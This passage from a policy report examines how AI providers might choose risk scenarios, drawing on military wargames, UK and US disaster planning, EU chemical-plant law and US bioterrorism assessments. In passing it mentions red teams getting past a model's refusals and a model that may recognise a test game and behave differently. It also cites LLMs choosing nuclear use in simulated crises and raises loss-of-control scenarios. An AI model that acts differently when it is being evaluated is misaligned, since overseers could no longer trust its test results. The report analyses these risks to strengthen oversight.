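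Real models have many more inputs, and PRIM can give erratic results when there are few runs. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, reduced this problem by training a second model on the simulation's results and using it to label many new cases. Their method needed 75% fewer simulation runs on average. CART, a common alternative that builds a decision tree, often scores better on density and coverage, but *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

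A provider's bigger problem is building a reliable simulation. Engineers can simulate a power grid from known physical laws, but nobody has a comparably reliable model of how criminals choose targets or how a hospital improvises. The risk models of Murray and colleagues could be a starting point because their inputs are easy to vary. The resulting scenarios would describe weak points in the model, and experts would still have to judge whether those weak points exist in reality.

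If the search produces too many scenarios, the provider has to choose among them. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) proposes selecting a few that expose weaknesses in the plan and differ from each other. This method would suit the planning sets discussed earlier.

### What wargames add

A computer simulation usually follows rules written in advance. In a wargame, people make decisions and then face the consequences, including an opponent's reaction. This makes a wargame better at exposing a plan that works only against a passive enemy.

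The most famous example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise that cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people in computer simulations and live manoeuvres. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the "red team", which played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He expected the Americans to intercept his communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle messenger. When the US fleet approached, he attacked first with missiles and small boats, and sank an aircraft carrier and more than a dozen other ships.

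The organisers restored the ships and continued. They restricted the red team, for instance by telling it to leave its air defences exposed, and Van Riper stepped down as its commander. He complained that the organisers had scripted the rest of the game to make the US concepts succeed. The organisers replied that the event was also a training exercise, and that stopping after a few days would have wasted the time of thousands of troops. The military command that ran the exercise later acknowledged in its report that it had constrained the red team so much that the outcome was scripted.

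Restarting the game was reasonable, since the live forces still had things to practise. But it was a mistake to treat the later, scripted success as evidence for the concepts. A provider can face the same choice when a red team gets past its model's refusals in the first hour. It may repair the safeguard and continue, because the monitoring and account bans also need testing. But the Model Report should include the first result and any new restrictions on the red team.

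For a more systematic study published in January 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times under different assumptions. The invasion failed in most runs, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Taiwan lost when it fought alone. Comparing the runs showed that the outcome depended heavily on a few conditions, especially whether US forces could operate from bases in Japan.

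The 24 results do not give the probability of a Chinese victory, because the researchers chose which assumptions to vary and how often to play each version. A different selection would have changed the number of victories. Repeating a single version wouldn't help much unless it were played many times. If the defenders won two of three identical games, a standard 95% confidence interval for their true chance of winning would run from about 9% to 99%. Even this range assumes that the rules are realistic and the players are typical.

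### How reliable are military wargames?

The Pentagon has promoted wargames since 2015, but has had trouble learning from them. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) found that the Pentagon stored information about games in systems that did not share data. None of the five military services GAO examined had standard education or qualifications for people who run wargames. The Pentagon also relied on outside providers, such as contractors and research centres, without assessing the risks. It agreed with GAO's recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*.

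These findings concern the management of wargames more than their accuracy, which is harder to assess because most of the wars they simulate never happen. *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, goes further and says that bad data and institutional bias have influenced many wargame reports. Becca Wasser, who led CNAS's gaming laboratory, warned in the same magazine article against relying on games alone to promote a concept or capability. She said that two participants can draw different lessons from the same game.

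A surprising move in a game is therefore a good reason to investigate. If the red team reaches the hospitals through a payroll company that nobody had considered, the provider has learned something even if the game was otherwise unrealistic. It can then check how many hospitals use such a company. But it cannot infer from the game that 30% of attackers would choose that route.

### Exercises about advanced AI

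Several organisations have adapted these games to AI. RAND has run "Day After" games about advanced AI, using a format it developed in the 1990s for nuclear crises. In the original format, participants respond to a future crisis, then to its aftermath, and then return to the present to discuss how to prevent the crisis or prepare for it. A provider could use the last step to turn a scenario into a list of safeguards, each with a person responsible for it.

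Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams represent governments and AI companies that compete over several years of technological progress. In a 2025 article in *Futures*, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what the game's facilitators had observed in 43 games. Races between the teams were often destabilising, cybersecurity was critical, and players made international agreements that proved fragile. These are the facilitators' impressions of a game they helped to run, and its rules may have encouraged some of the patterns. The observations are more useful for exploring how competition could weaken safeguards than for testing a particular model.

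*AI 2027*, a widely read story about rapid AI progress published in April 2025, also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. These are discussion games without a detailed simulation, which makes them easy to repeat.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, with government officials and AI companies, and in January 2025 published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. These exercises come closest to what a provider needs, because they led to a procedure that staff can follow. A provider could run a similar exercise to find out whether its staff know whom to call when a hospital reports an attack at night.

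Language models can also play the games, which makes it practical to run a game hundreds of times. But they may not behave like the people they represent. In a study that Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026, leading models played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used nuclear weapons in almost every game. A provider that used models to play criminals would need to compare the models' decisions with those of human players before trusting the results.

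Loss of control is harder to wargame because someone has to play the AI system. A human player brings human motives, such as wanting to win, and may invent a cunning adversary that no training process would produce. If the provider uses its own model as the player, the model may recognise the game and behave differently. One solution is to give the human player a fixed tendency from the scenario, such as "treat every interruption as a failure", and see how the engineers cope with it.

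### What carries over to the Code?

The practice of naming assumptions is the easiest part of defence planning to carry over. A provider could list perhaps five assumptions for each scenario and record how changing each one affects the conclusion. If the hospital plan is acceptable only while the criminals have less than €60,000, the AI Office should be able to see that figure. The list would also supply the failure conditions that Measure 7.2 requires.

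Red teams are common at AI companies, but they often test only the model. A wargame would also include the people who monitor accounts, answer police requests and decide whether to suspend a service. The red team needs to be independent enough that the provider can't change the rules after losing. Repeating the wargame is worthwhile if the assumptions change between runs and the provider reports every run.

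Some features of defence planning depend on conditions AI providers lack. Military planners can study the ships, bases and doctrine of a known country, but a provider has to consider unknown criminals, and loss of control may involve no adversary. The Pentagon's scenarios also ultimately serve one person, the Secretary of Defense, who can order the services to use a common set. A provider's scenarios have to serve both its own management and the AI Office, whose needs may differ, and its competitors have no duty to use the same scenarios.

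The secrecy of defence planning is also a poor model for AI providers. The Pentagon can share classified scenarios among officials with security clearance, although officials told GAO that classification was a growing obstacle even inside the department. AI providers compete with each other and have no common system for sharing secret scenarios. If each provider kept its scenarios secret, outside experts could not point out what was missing from them.

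### Who benefits from the scenario?

Defence scenarios help the armed services justify their budgets. A service gains when a scenario calls for its ships or aircraft, and loses when the scenario shows that another service could do the job more cheaply. Fitzsimmons reports that many in the Pentagon saw complex scenario analysis as a convenient way to defend the services' existing priorities.

The armed services may prefer a large threat that only their forces can defeat, but an AI provider earns money by releasing models, so it benefits from scenarios in which its existing safeguards are sufficient. It may prefer a threat just serious enough to show that it takes safety seriously. In its scenarios, attackers might always be amateurs, monitoring might always work, and the harm might always begin after the point where the model refuses. Some providers could also gain from exaggeration, since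 a frightening scenario can advertise a model's abilities or strengthen the case for rules that burden smaller competitors.

Neither incentive proves that a particular scenario is wrong. It is useful to check whether the set contains any case in which the provider's current plan fails and, if so, what the provider did about it. Someone outside the release team should also choose which assumptions to vary. The Pentagon's experience suggests making this compulsory, because its services were allowed to question their assumptions for years but seldom did so without an order.

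## What does disaster planning show about choosing scenarios?

Disaster planning suggests that a provider should describe several versions of each risk, publish how it selects them, and link each version to something the provider must be able to do. The United States tried a fixed national list of scenarios and later abandoned it. Britain planned for an influenza pandemic, but the pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus. EU law on chemical plants is closer to the Code because it requires scenarios without setting their number, but it also requires inspections. All these systems rely on records of past disasters and knowledge of physical processes, and AI providers have much less of both.

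### Why the United States gave up its fixed list

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government wanted federal, state and local agencies to prepare for the same dangers. By 2005 the White House's Homeland Security Council had drafted 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve were attacks, including a 10-kiloton nuclear bomb in a city, a release of anthrax, contaminated food and a cyberattack. The other three were an influenza pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane. Each scenario included estimates of deaths and damage, which officials used to identify the tasks and capabilities the country would need.

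A shared list lets a government ask every city about the same scenarios, but some may not suit a particular city. A town far from the coast gains little from planning for a hurricane. Twelve of the 15 scenarios were attacks, so the list also reflected the fears of the years after 2001 more than the disasters most places face. Many of the scenarios overlapped. Four were chemical attacks that called for much the same response, and in 2007 officials combined the 15 into eight sets. Including a disaster on the list also did not guarantee readiness for it. The draft already included a major hurricane when Katrina overwhelmed the authorities in August 2005.

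President Obama replaced the policy behind the list in 2011. According to FEMA's *Presidential Policy Directive 8 (PPD-8)*, a page by the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the new policy bases preparedness on "core capabilities". These are things a community must be able to do whatever the cause of the disaster, such as sheltering people or restoring communications. From 2012, FEMA asked states and cities to choose their own dangers through the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). In its current form, the process has three steps:

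1. The community lists realistic threats and hazards that would severely test its capabilities.
2. It describes each one, including the place, the time, the size and the likely effects, such as how many people would need shelter.
3. It sets a target for each capability, based on those effects.

Suppose a city plans for an earthquake that leaves 8,000 people without homes and a flood that leaves 3,000 without homes. A single target of sheltering 8,000 people within 24 hours would cover both. The city can therefore add scenarios without adding a target for each one.

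Local choice also has drawbacks. Communities at first described effects in their own words, so FEMA could not easily add up the results. In 2018 it introduced standard wording for effects and targets. Communities also assess themselves, so a city can leave out a threat it would rather not consider.

This history makes a stronger case for common measurements under the Code than for common scenarios. The AI Office could let each provider choose the attackers and accidents in its scenarios but ask all providers to report the same quantities, such as the attacker's budget, the number of people harmed and the days needed to recover.

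### How Britain chooses a reasonable worst case

The British government's classified National Security Risk Assessment contains a "reasonable worst case" for every risk, and the National Risk Register is the public version of the assessment. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines a reasonable worst case as the worst plausible version of a risk, once officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes.

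The list is selective on purpose. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, aims for risks that represent the wider landscape and help planners prepare for common consequences, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published the guidance that officials used before the pandemic, which set three main tests for a scenario:

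- **Plausibility:** It had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, officials could instead show that someone had the intent and the capability, and that the country was vulnerable.
- **Impact:** It would cause considerable harm and be a major challenge for the government.
- **Representativeness:** Its consequences were not too similar to those of another scenario on the list.

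(The guidance also prints the 1 in 100,000 threshold as 0.00001%, which is a slip for 0.001%.)

When a department proposed a new scenario, a steering group asked whether its consequences were unique, whether it was much more likely than similar scenarios, and how it would affect planning. These questions resemble the test suggested earlier for the Code's scenarios. The group could also reject a scenario if its description was too specific to assess. Rejected scenarios went on a list for later review.

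The responsible department then wrote the scenario, with advice from experts, and scored its impact, including deaths and effects on the economy and essential services. Today both impact and likelihood have scores from 1 to 5. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and 5 means above 25%.

Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but attacks over only two, because malicious threats change faster. Readers can therefore mistake equal scores for equal annual rates. A 5% chance of a flood over five years is about 1% a year, while a 5% chance of an attack over two years is about 2.5% a year. A provider that compares misuse with accidents should use the same period for both, or at least state the periods clearly.

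The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the current edition, came out on 14 July and covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. Officials added a "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, and raised the impact score for the loss of drinking water to the highest level after further analysis.

### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

Before 2020, the British assessment's two worst cases for human infectious disease were an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of a new disease. The second was modelled on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003.

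| Scenario or event | UK deaths | UK illness |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic, 2014 and 2016 assessments | 750,000 | Half the population |
| Influenza pandemic, 2019 assessment | 820,000 | 32.8 million people |
| New infectious disease, 2014 and 2019 assessments | 200 | 2,000 people |
| New infectious disease, 2016 assessment | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 people |
| Covid-19, official figures to June 2023 | Over 225,000 | 22 million cases |

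Covid-19 fell into the wide gap between the two scenarios. The inquiry's chair, Hallett (2024), concluded in *Module 1 report* that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The influenza scenario was severe enough, since it assumed more than three times as many deaths as Covid-19 had caused by mid-2023, but it was the wrong kind of scenario, and officials had treated it as representative of all pandemics. The health department based the other scenario only on SARS, which implied that a new disease other than influenza would never spread widely enough to become a pandemic.

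The assumptions about safeguards were just as important. Planners left possible government measures out of the influenza scenario because their effect would depend on the virus. In the scenario for a new disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Neither scenario covered how to stop a disease already spreading on a huge scale. Planners concentrated on coping with illness and death, and the country had no system of testing, tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly.

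Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, called this a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the inquiry that he "half" agreed. He thought officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that a plan for when everything else fails was still sensible.

Hallett also found that the risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly cited a national health department plan for SARS that may never have existed. When the inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim documents from two health agencies. Reviewers of an AI provider's scenarios could make the same check. If a scenario assumes that staff will suspend a criminal's account within an hour, the reviewers should ask to see the procedure and the duty roster.

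The response to a disaster can also cause harm, and the assessments largely left this out. Lockdown accounted for part of a 25% fall in the UK's economic output between February and April 2020, but nobody had assessed that risk in advance. A provider faces a smaller version of this problem if it plans to switch a model off. If hospitals use the model to schedule operations, the scenario should include what happens to the hospitals when the model stops.

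Officials had a serious defence of their planning. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessment from 2016 to 2020, said that no government can plan for everything, and that her staff realistically lacked the capacity to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. They aimed instead to identify useful capabilities and adapt them quickly. Two expert witnesses on infectious disease agreed that nobody could reasonably expect the country to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale.

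Hallett accepted that preparedness has limits but rejected the claim that Covid-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan". The SARS and MERS outbreaks had already shown what coronaviruses could do. Her conclusion is persuasive even allowing for hindsight, because planners could have covered much of the gap by adding one easily imagined scenario, in which a new respiratory virus spreads as widely as influenza.

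The report recommended that governments assess a range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on single worst cases. These assessments should cover prevention as well as response, and take account of how several risks could combine, long-term risks, vulnerable people and what the country is able to do. Hallett wanted less weight on likelihood, since a very unlikely event can still justify preparation.

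### Has the British method changed?

In its response, the UK Government (2025) accepted much of this. It agreed that planning should not depend on a single scenario, and pointed out that departments already had to produce several when they assessed a risk. But it still considered a reasonable worst case the right benchmark for general capabilities that can be used in many emergencies.

Planning for one demanding case works well when milder cases need less of the same thing. A country with enough hospital beds for 800,000 seriously ill people has enough for 200,000. This approach works badly when another case needs something different, such as millions of laboratory tests. The government's argument therefore helps planners decide how much of a capability to build, but gives them little help in choosing which capabilities to build.

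Some changes came quickly. The 2023 register replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario, and planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). For the first time, a "red team" challenged the government's assessment of its 23 response capabilities. The government still assessed those capabilities against a set of reasonable worst cases.

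The central method has changed more slowly. In July 2025 the UK Government promised to review how to give variations and additional scenarios more prominence. The review was still under way a year later, and the Cabinet Office expected to apply its lessons from 2027, about three years after Hallett's report.

The government is also working on a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method in 2021. The pilot would assess how well the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios instead of ranking risks by likelihood. The academy's *Building resilience* advises organisations to review each risk as often as technology and society change it, rather than at a standard interval. That advice suits AI better than a fixed timetable, although the Code's regular reviews are still a useful minimum.

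Planners also find it hard to give up a single worst case. The UK Health Security Agency now publishes its own assessment of health risks across seven themes, including combined events. The agency again develops a reasonable worst case for each hazard, as its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) describes.

### Chemical plants: the closest parallel in EU law

The European Union's Seveso III Directive, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), applies to sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. It is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of toxic dioxin in 1976. Under Article 10, operators of the most hazardous sites must write a safety report demonstrating that they have identified possible major-accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures to prevent such accidents and limit their consequences.

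Annex II specifies what the report must contain. Its wording is noticeably firmer than that of Measure 2.2.

| Question | Seveso III | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Which scenarios? | "Possible major-accident scenarios" | "Appropriate" scenarios for each identified systemic risk |
| How many? | No number | No number, but it must be appropriate |
| How much detail? | A "detailed description" | An appropriate level |
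| Probability | The probability, or the conditions under which the accident occurs | Not part of Measure 2.2; comes later, under Measure 3.4 |
| Causes | A summary of possible triggers, inside or outside the plant | Not part of Measure 2.2; pathways come under Measure 3.3 |
| Must the authority receive the scenarios? | Yes, in the safety report | Debatable |

The last row shows what is probably the most important difference. The directive does not specify how many accidents an operator must describe, but the operator has to defend its selection to an authority that can read every description.

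The "or" in the probability row allows for different traditions. Dutch authorities have long relied on calculated probabilities, and limit the risk of death at nearby homes to one in a million a year. German practice has relied more on assessing the consequences of a chosen accident and keeping a safe distance from it. An operator that cannot calculate a reliable probability can still describe what would have to go wrong for the accident to happen.

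The authority examines the safety report and tells the operator its conclusions. For a new plant, it does this before the plant starts up. It must prohibit a plant from operating if the safety measures are seriously deficient. Parltrack's *2010/0377(COD) Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances* notes that Seveso III also brought in stricter inspection standards. Inspectors visit the most hazardous sites at least once a year, unless a systematic hazard assessment justifies a different schedule. They check whether the report matches site conditions and whether the operator can show that it has taken appropriate measures.

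An inspector can do this by following one scenario through the plant. If the report says that an automatic valve would stop a chlorine leak within 30 seconds, the inspector can look for the valve, ask when it was last tested, and check whether the night shift knows what the alarm means. The scenarios also help local authorities write emergency plans for the area and decide what people may build nearby.

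The European Union justifies this outside scrutiny in the directive's recitals by saying that the operator bears only part of the cost of a major accident, while the rest falls on the surrounding country and sometimes on its neighbours. The same is true of AI providers, whose customers and victims may be in any EU country.

### Disasters that cross borders

EU countries also build scenarios together. Under the EU Civil Protection Mechanism, a country overwhelmed by a disaster can ask others for rescue teams, aircraft or supplies. Since a 2021 amendment, the EU decision that governs the Mechanism has required the Commission and the member states to include scenarios in their joint planning for disasters likely to affect more than one country. These disasters can be natural, such as floods, wildfires and earthquakes, or man-made, such as industrial and radiological accidents. The decision does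 not set a number of scenarios or a closed list of hazards.

The scenarios help the EU decide which shared equipment and teams it needs. A forest fire that one country could fight alone may become a European problem if three other countries have fires in the same week and nobody has aircraft to lend. Countries that each plan only for their own worst case would miss this. AI providers could similarly overlook the risk of criminals combining several companies' models, using one to find a flaw and another to write the fraudulent emails.

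According to the European Commission, member states must also improve their data on disaster losses so that scenarios are based on better evidence. The range of scenarios is still changing. The European Commission (2025) published recommendations on the Mechanism's response capacities, which include considering conflict and war when developing the scenarios further.

### What could a provider borrow?

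A provider could start by writing each major scenario at several levels of severity and asking what it would have to do at each level. The table shows this for the invented attack on hospitals.

| Severity | What happens | What the provider must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The criminals reach 5 hospitals, which recover in three days | Find and close all the group's accounts within a day |
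| Reasonable worst case | They reach 40 hospitals, which need two weeks | Do the same within an hour, at any time of night, and tell the authorities how the model helped |
| Beyond the worst case | They also destroy the backups, and the hospitals need three months | Prevent the attack, for example by offering advanced hacking capabilities only to vetted customers |

The first two rows need faster versions of the same response. In the third, closing the accounts comes too late to limit most of the harm, so the provider has to consider a different safeguard. This is also why a provider shouldn't discard every scenario beyond its reasonable worst case, even if it decides not to prepare fully for them.

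Varying only the size would repeat the British mistake. The criminals might instead quietly copy patient records for a year, without locking them, and then threaten to publish them. Every hospital would stay open, but offline backups would not help against this attack.

Each version should state which safeguards it assumes are working. The two British disease scenarios made opposite assumptions, which made them hard to compare.

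A provider could adapt the British questions as its criteria for selecting scenarios. These criteria would be easy to publish because they reveal nothing about how to carry out an attack. Readers could then judge the selection method even if the scenarios remained secret.

Independent inspection would require more from the AI Office. Its staff could use their existing powers to pick one scenario and trace it through the provider's tests, monitoring and emergency procedures. Checking a few scenarios thoroughly would probably reveal more than reading all of them quickly, and would suit a small office.

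### Where the comparison breaks down

Chemical plants have a long accident record. According to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2017)665* (2017), 490 accidents were reported to the EU's accident database between 2000 and 2014. Of these, 421 met the legal criteria for a major accident, which is about 30 a year. The rules cover more than 10,000 sites, so there was less than one major accident a year for every 300 sites. Engineers can also use failure rates for common parts such as pumps and valves, and calculate how far a gas cloud is likely to travel in a given wind.

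No comparable record exists for catastrophes involving advanced AI, and a short period without one proves very little. If an event has the same chance p of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten years without a catastrophe would rule out only annual chances above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing from experience alone that the chance is below the old British threshold of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 years without one. British officials don't have records that long either, but for many hazards they can fill the gap with physics, geology or experience from other countries.

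AI models also change much faster than chemical plants. A plant's operator normally reviews its safety report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when new facts justify it. A chlorine tank behaves much the same after five years, but an AI provider may release several models in one year, each with abilities the last one lacked. Even a good record of incidents with older models could therefore be misleading about the risks of a new one.

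Some parts of a scenario have more data behind them than others. Hospitals have suffered many ransomware attacks, so a provider can find evidence about how long hospitals take to recover, what the disruption costs and how often backups fail. The least certain part is how much a new model would add to the risk, and a provider should show that uncertainty separately instead of hiding it in one overall probability.

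Two of the older rules also work without accident statistics. For misuse, a provider can use the British test for attacks and ask whether anyone has the intent and capability, and whether the target is vulnerable. For loss of control, there may be no intent to assess, so the second option in Seveso III fits better. The provider can list the conditions behind an accident like the one in the invented data centres and check how many are already present.

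## What does biosecurity show about scenarios with a deliberate attacker?

Unlike a storm, an attacker who learns of a new defence may pick another target. American biosecurity planners have argued about how to handle this difference since the early 2000s. Their experience suggests that a provider should review its misuse scenarios whenever it adds a safeguard, and should state which attacker each test represents. A detailed scenario can also help someone carry out the attack, which is not a concern when planning for storms.

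### How the 2006 bioterrorism assessment worked

In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of biological threats, and in 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents (germs and toxins) by the number of deaths expected from terrorist use.

DHS's analysts built an event tree with 17 stages, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a 2008 review. At 12 stages the terrorists made a choice, such as what kind of place to attack, and at the other five the defenders had a chance to stop or detect the attack. Experts estimated how likely each branch was, given what had happened at earlier stages. Each path through the tree was one scenario, and its probability was the product of its branches'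 probabilities.

A tree with 17 stages and only two branches at each stage would have 2¹⁷ = 131,072 paths. In the real trees, many paths ended early because the attack failed, and the number of scenarios ranged from 1,184 for one agent to 192,928 for another. The experts gave ranges instead of single probabilities, and the computer recalculated each agent's tree 500 times using values drawn from those ranges.

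DHS then rescaled the results so that the average risks of all 28 agents added up to 1. Readers could see that one agent posed twice the risk of another, but not whether that meant 20 deaths or 20,000. The reviewers couldn't undo the rescaling, because DHS did not disclose the figure it had divided by. They suspected DHS had wanted to soften some stark results.

### Can probabilities describe an attacker's choices?

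DHS had asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review its method. In 2008 the council's committee advised against basing any decision on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

The committee's main objection was that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as chance events. Experts fixed the probability of each choice in advance, but real attackers watch the defences and adjust. The committee thought the probability of a choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The tree also treated the government's own defensive choices as random, as another National Academies chapter points out.

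The invented hospital attack shows how this can mislead. Suppose experts expect 70% of criminal groups to attack through a shared software supplier, which would close 40 hospitals, and 30% to attack through a payroll company, which would close 20. On average, an attack would close 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34 hospitals. The supplier then improves its security, so an attack through it would close only 5.

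| Assumption about the criminals | Hospitals closed by an average attack |
|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 34 |
| After it, if 70% still choose the supplier | 9.5 |
| After it, if all of them switch to the payroll company | 20 |

The improvement still helps in the last row, but much less than the fixed probabilities suggest. A provider can make the same mistake if it strengthens its chatbot's refusals and assumes that criminals will not try its coding agent instead.

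The committee also found that the assessment was more complex than its data could support. The disease-spread model needed data that nobody had for the listed agents. One stage of the tree covered repeated attacks, although the first attack would probably change every assumption behind the second. Experts had to supply a range for each probability, although a single expected value would have given the same result. A ranking based on 192,928 scenarios may depend on the same few guesses as one based on 20, even though it looks better founded.

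### The department's reply, and what changed

DHS (2008) rejected the central criticism in a detailed response to a draft of the review. It said that its experts, who came from the intelligence agencies, had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they estimated the probabilities. DHS also criticized the committee's alternative models, in which the terrorist always chooses the attack that does the most damage. It argued that this amounts to planning for the worst case, since even the US government could not always predict which attack would be worst, and that a realistic model would need to use the consequences terrorists expect.

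DHS had a good point about the alternative, since real attackers have habits, limited skills and mistaken beliefs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, worried about the opposite problem from the committee, that DHS already put too much weight on high-consequence attacks and too little on what actual adversaries intended. DHS's defence of its experts was weaker. An expert can allow for a clever attacker when making an estimate, but the estimate goes out of date once the defences change, and somebody then has to ask the expert again.

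DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. After 2010, it did not publish another full version of its risk assessment until 2017. By then, according to GAO, officials reported that they had acted on 12 of the 13 recommendations. They had added models of adversaries' decisions, and they recorded whether each expert's input came from official reporting or personal opinion. They kept the probability ranges the committee had wanted them to drop. GAO did not check whether the changes solved the problems.

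The 2017 version of the assessment was still complex. It had more than 5 billion scenarios, about 600,000 of which had predicted effects, and it drew on a survey of 15 experts. However, DHS had found that it could use the assessment to choose laboratory research, by looking for inputs that were very uncertain and had a large effect on the results. A provider could likewise look for the uncertain assumption that most affects its risk estimates, and test it in its next evaluation.

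It is less clear that the assessments guided preparations. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) reports that DHS spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments of these risks between 2004 and early 2012. The assessments directly informed only 2 of the 12 response plans GAO examined.

### Three exercises and one contested number

Tabletop exercises follow a single story instead of thousands of paths. In June 2001, former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, for an exercise called Dark Winter, in which they played the president's National Security Council during a smallpox attack. A biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University designed the exercise with three other organisations to let leaders experience the decisions such an attack would force on them. The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole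 country and soon ran short.

The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. Starting from 3,000 cases, their worst case reached 3 million by the fourth generation of infections. The table compares this with a rate of three infections per patient.

| Generation of infections | Each patient infects 10 | Each patient infects 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Second | 30,000 | 9,000 |
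| Third | 300,000 | 27,000 |
| Fourth | 3,000,000 | 81,000 |

Critics considered ten infections per patient much too high. Later in 2001, Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reviewed past outbreaks and found that patients had usually infected fewer than two others on average. They used three in their main model. Dark Winter's designers defended their figure with data from European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, and noted that few Americans still had strong immunity. Ten may be reasonable for the first days, before doctors recognise the disease, but it is a poor guide to later generations of cases, when hospitals isolate patients and people avoid crowds.

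The number of people each patient is assumed to infect affects which policy looks sensible. If it is ten, the outbreak soon spreads too fast for health workers to trace and vaccinate each patient's contacts, so a country seems to need vaccine for everyone. Tracing has a much better chance of working if the number is three. An exercise that used both numbers would have shown the players how much their conclusions depended on this assumption.

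Dark Winter's organisers briefed Congress and senior officials. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, the government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. In December 2002 it announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers, but only about 40,000 took part. Dark Winter helped bring smallpox to leaders' attention, though the real attacks probably influenced these decisions more.

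The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the successor to that biodefence centre, ran two later exercises. In Clade X, in May 2018, an extremist group released an engineered virus, which killed about 150 million people within 20 months because no vaccine was ready. The organisers used the scenario to argue that countries should be able to develop vaccines against new diseases in months instead of years. Event 201, in October 2019, had no attacker. A new coronavirus spread from animals to people and killed 65 million people in 18 months, while business leaders and officials discussed how to keep trade and travel going and how to counter false information.

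COVID-19 appeared within weeks of Event 201, and some people took the exercise for a prediction or even evidence of a plot. The organisers had chosen a coronavirus because SARS and MERS made such a pandemic plausible, and they denied having made a forecast. They published their recommendations in January 2020, too late for governments to prepare. It is hard to trace any major policy to either exercise.

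Official exercises have often had little effect because agencies did not consistently track failures from one exercise to the next. US agencies held 74 joint exercises on biological incidents between 2009 and 2019 but did not routinely look for recurring problems, according to HSToday's summary of GAO's *Biodefense* (2021). A provider that runs exercises should keep one list of the failures from all of them.

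### From a plausible scenario to a purchase

The United States has a more direct way of turning a biological scenario into a decision. Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, the government can buy medicines and vaccines that have almost no commercial market, because people would need them only after an attack. The main steps are:

1. DHS develops a material threat assessment, a plausible, high-consequence scenario for one agent. It estimates how many people an attack would expose.
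2. DHS decides whether the agent is a material threat to national security. This is the material threat determination.
3. The health department calculates how many of the exposed people would fall ill or die, with and without treatment.
4. It uses these results to decide which countermeasures the country needs, and how much of each to buy.

Planners can decide how much medicine to buy without a reliable estimate of an attack's probability, but the scenario has to be plausible. The size of the attack in the scenario can greatly change the amount they buy. If a medicine requires two doses per person, a scenario with 500,000 exposed people supports an order of 1 million doses, and one with 5 million exposed people supports an order of 10 million.

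The closest parallel in the Code is the acceptance determination, where a provider decides whether its safeguards are sufficient for the risks in its scenarios. The calculation with and without treatment resembles the Model Report's comparison of a model's risk with and without safeguards. But in the US, one department writes the scenario and another works out what to buy, while a provider writes the scenarios, judges its own safeguards and has an interest in the result.

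The American process had its own weaknesses. In 2011 GAO found that the two departments coordinated their work but had no written procedures for developing the assessments. GAO later confirmed that they had signed a joint plan in late 2012. A good scenario also doesn't guarantee a successful purchase. In 2004 the government ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million, but cancelled the contract two years later when the manufacturer missed a deadline for a clinical trial.

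### Who is the attacker in scenarios about AI?

Most published tests of AI-assisted biological misuse assume a novice attacker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says its developers chose the novice and the virus to convince the widest range of readers. This aim is reasonable, but the attacker who convinces the most readers may not be the most dangerous one to test.

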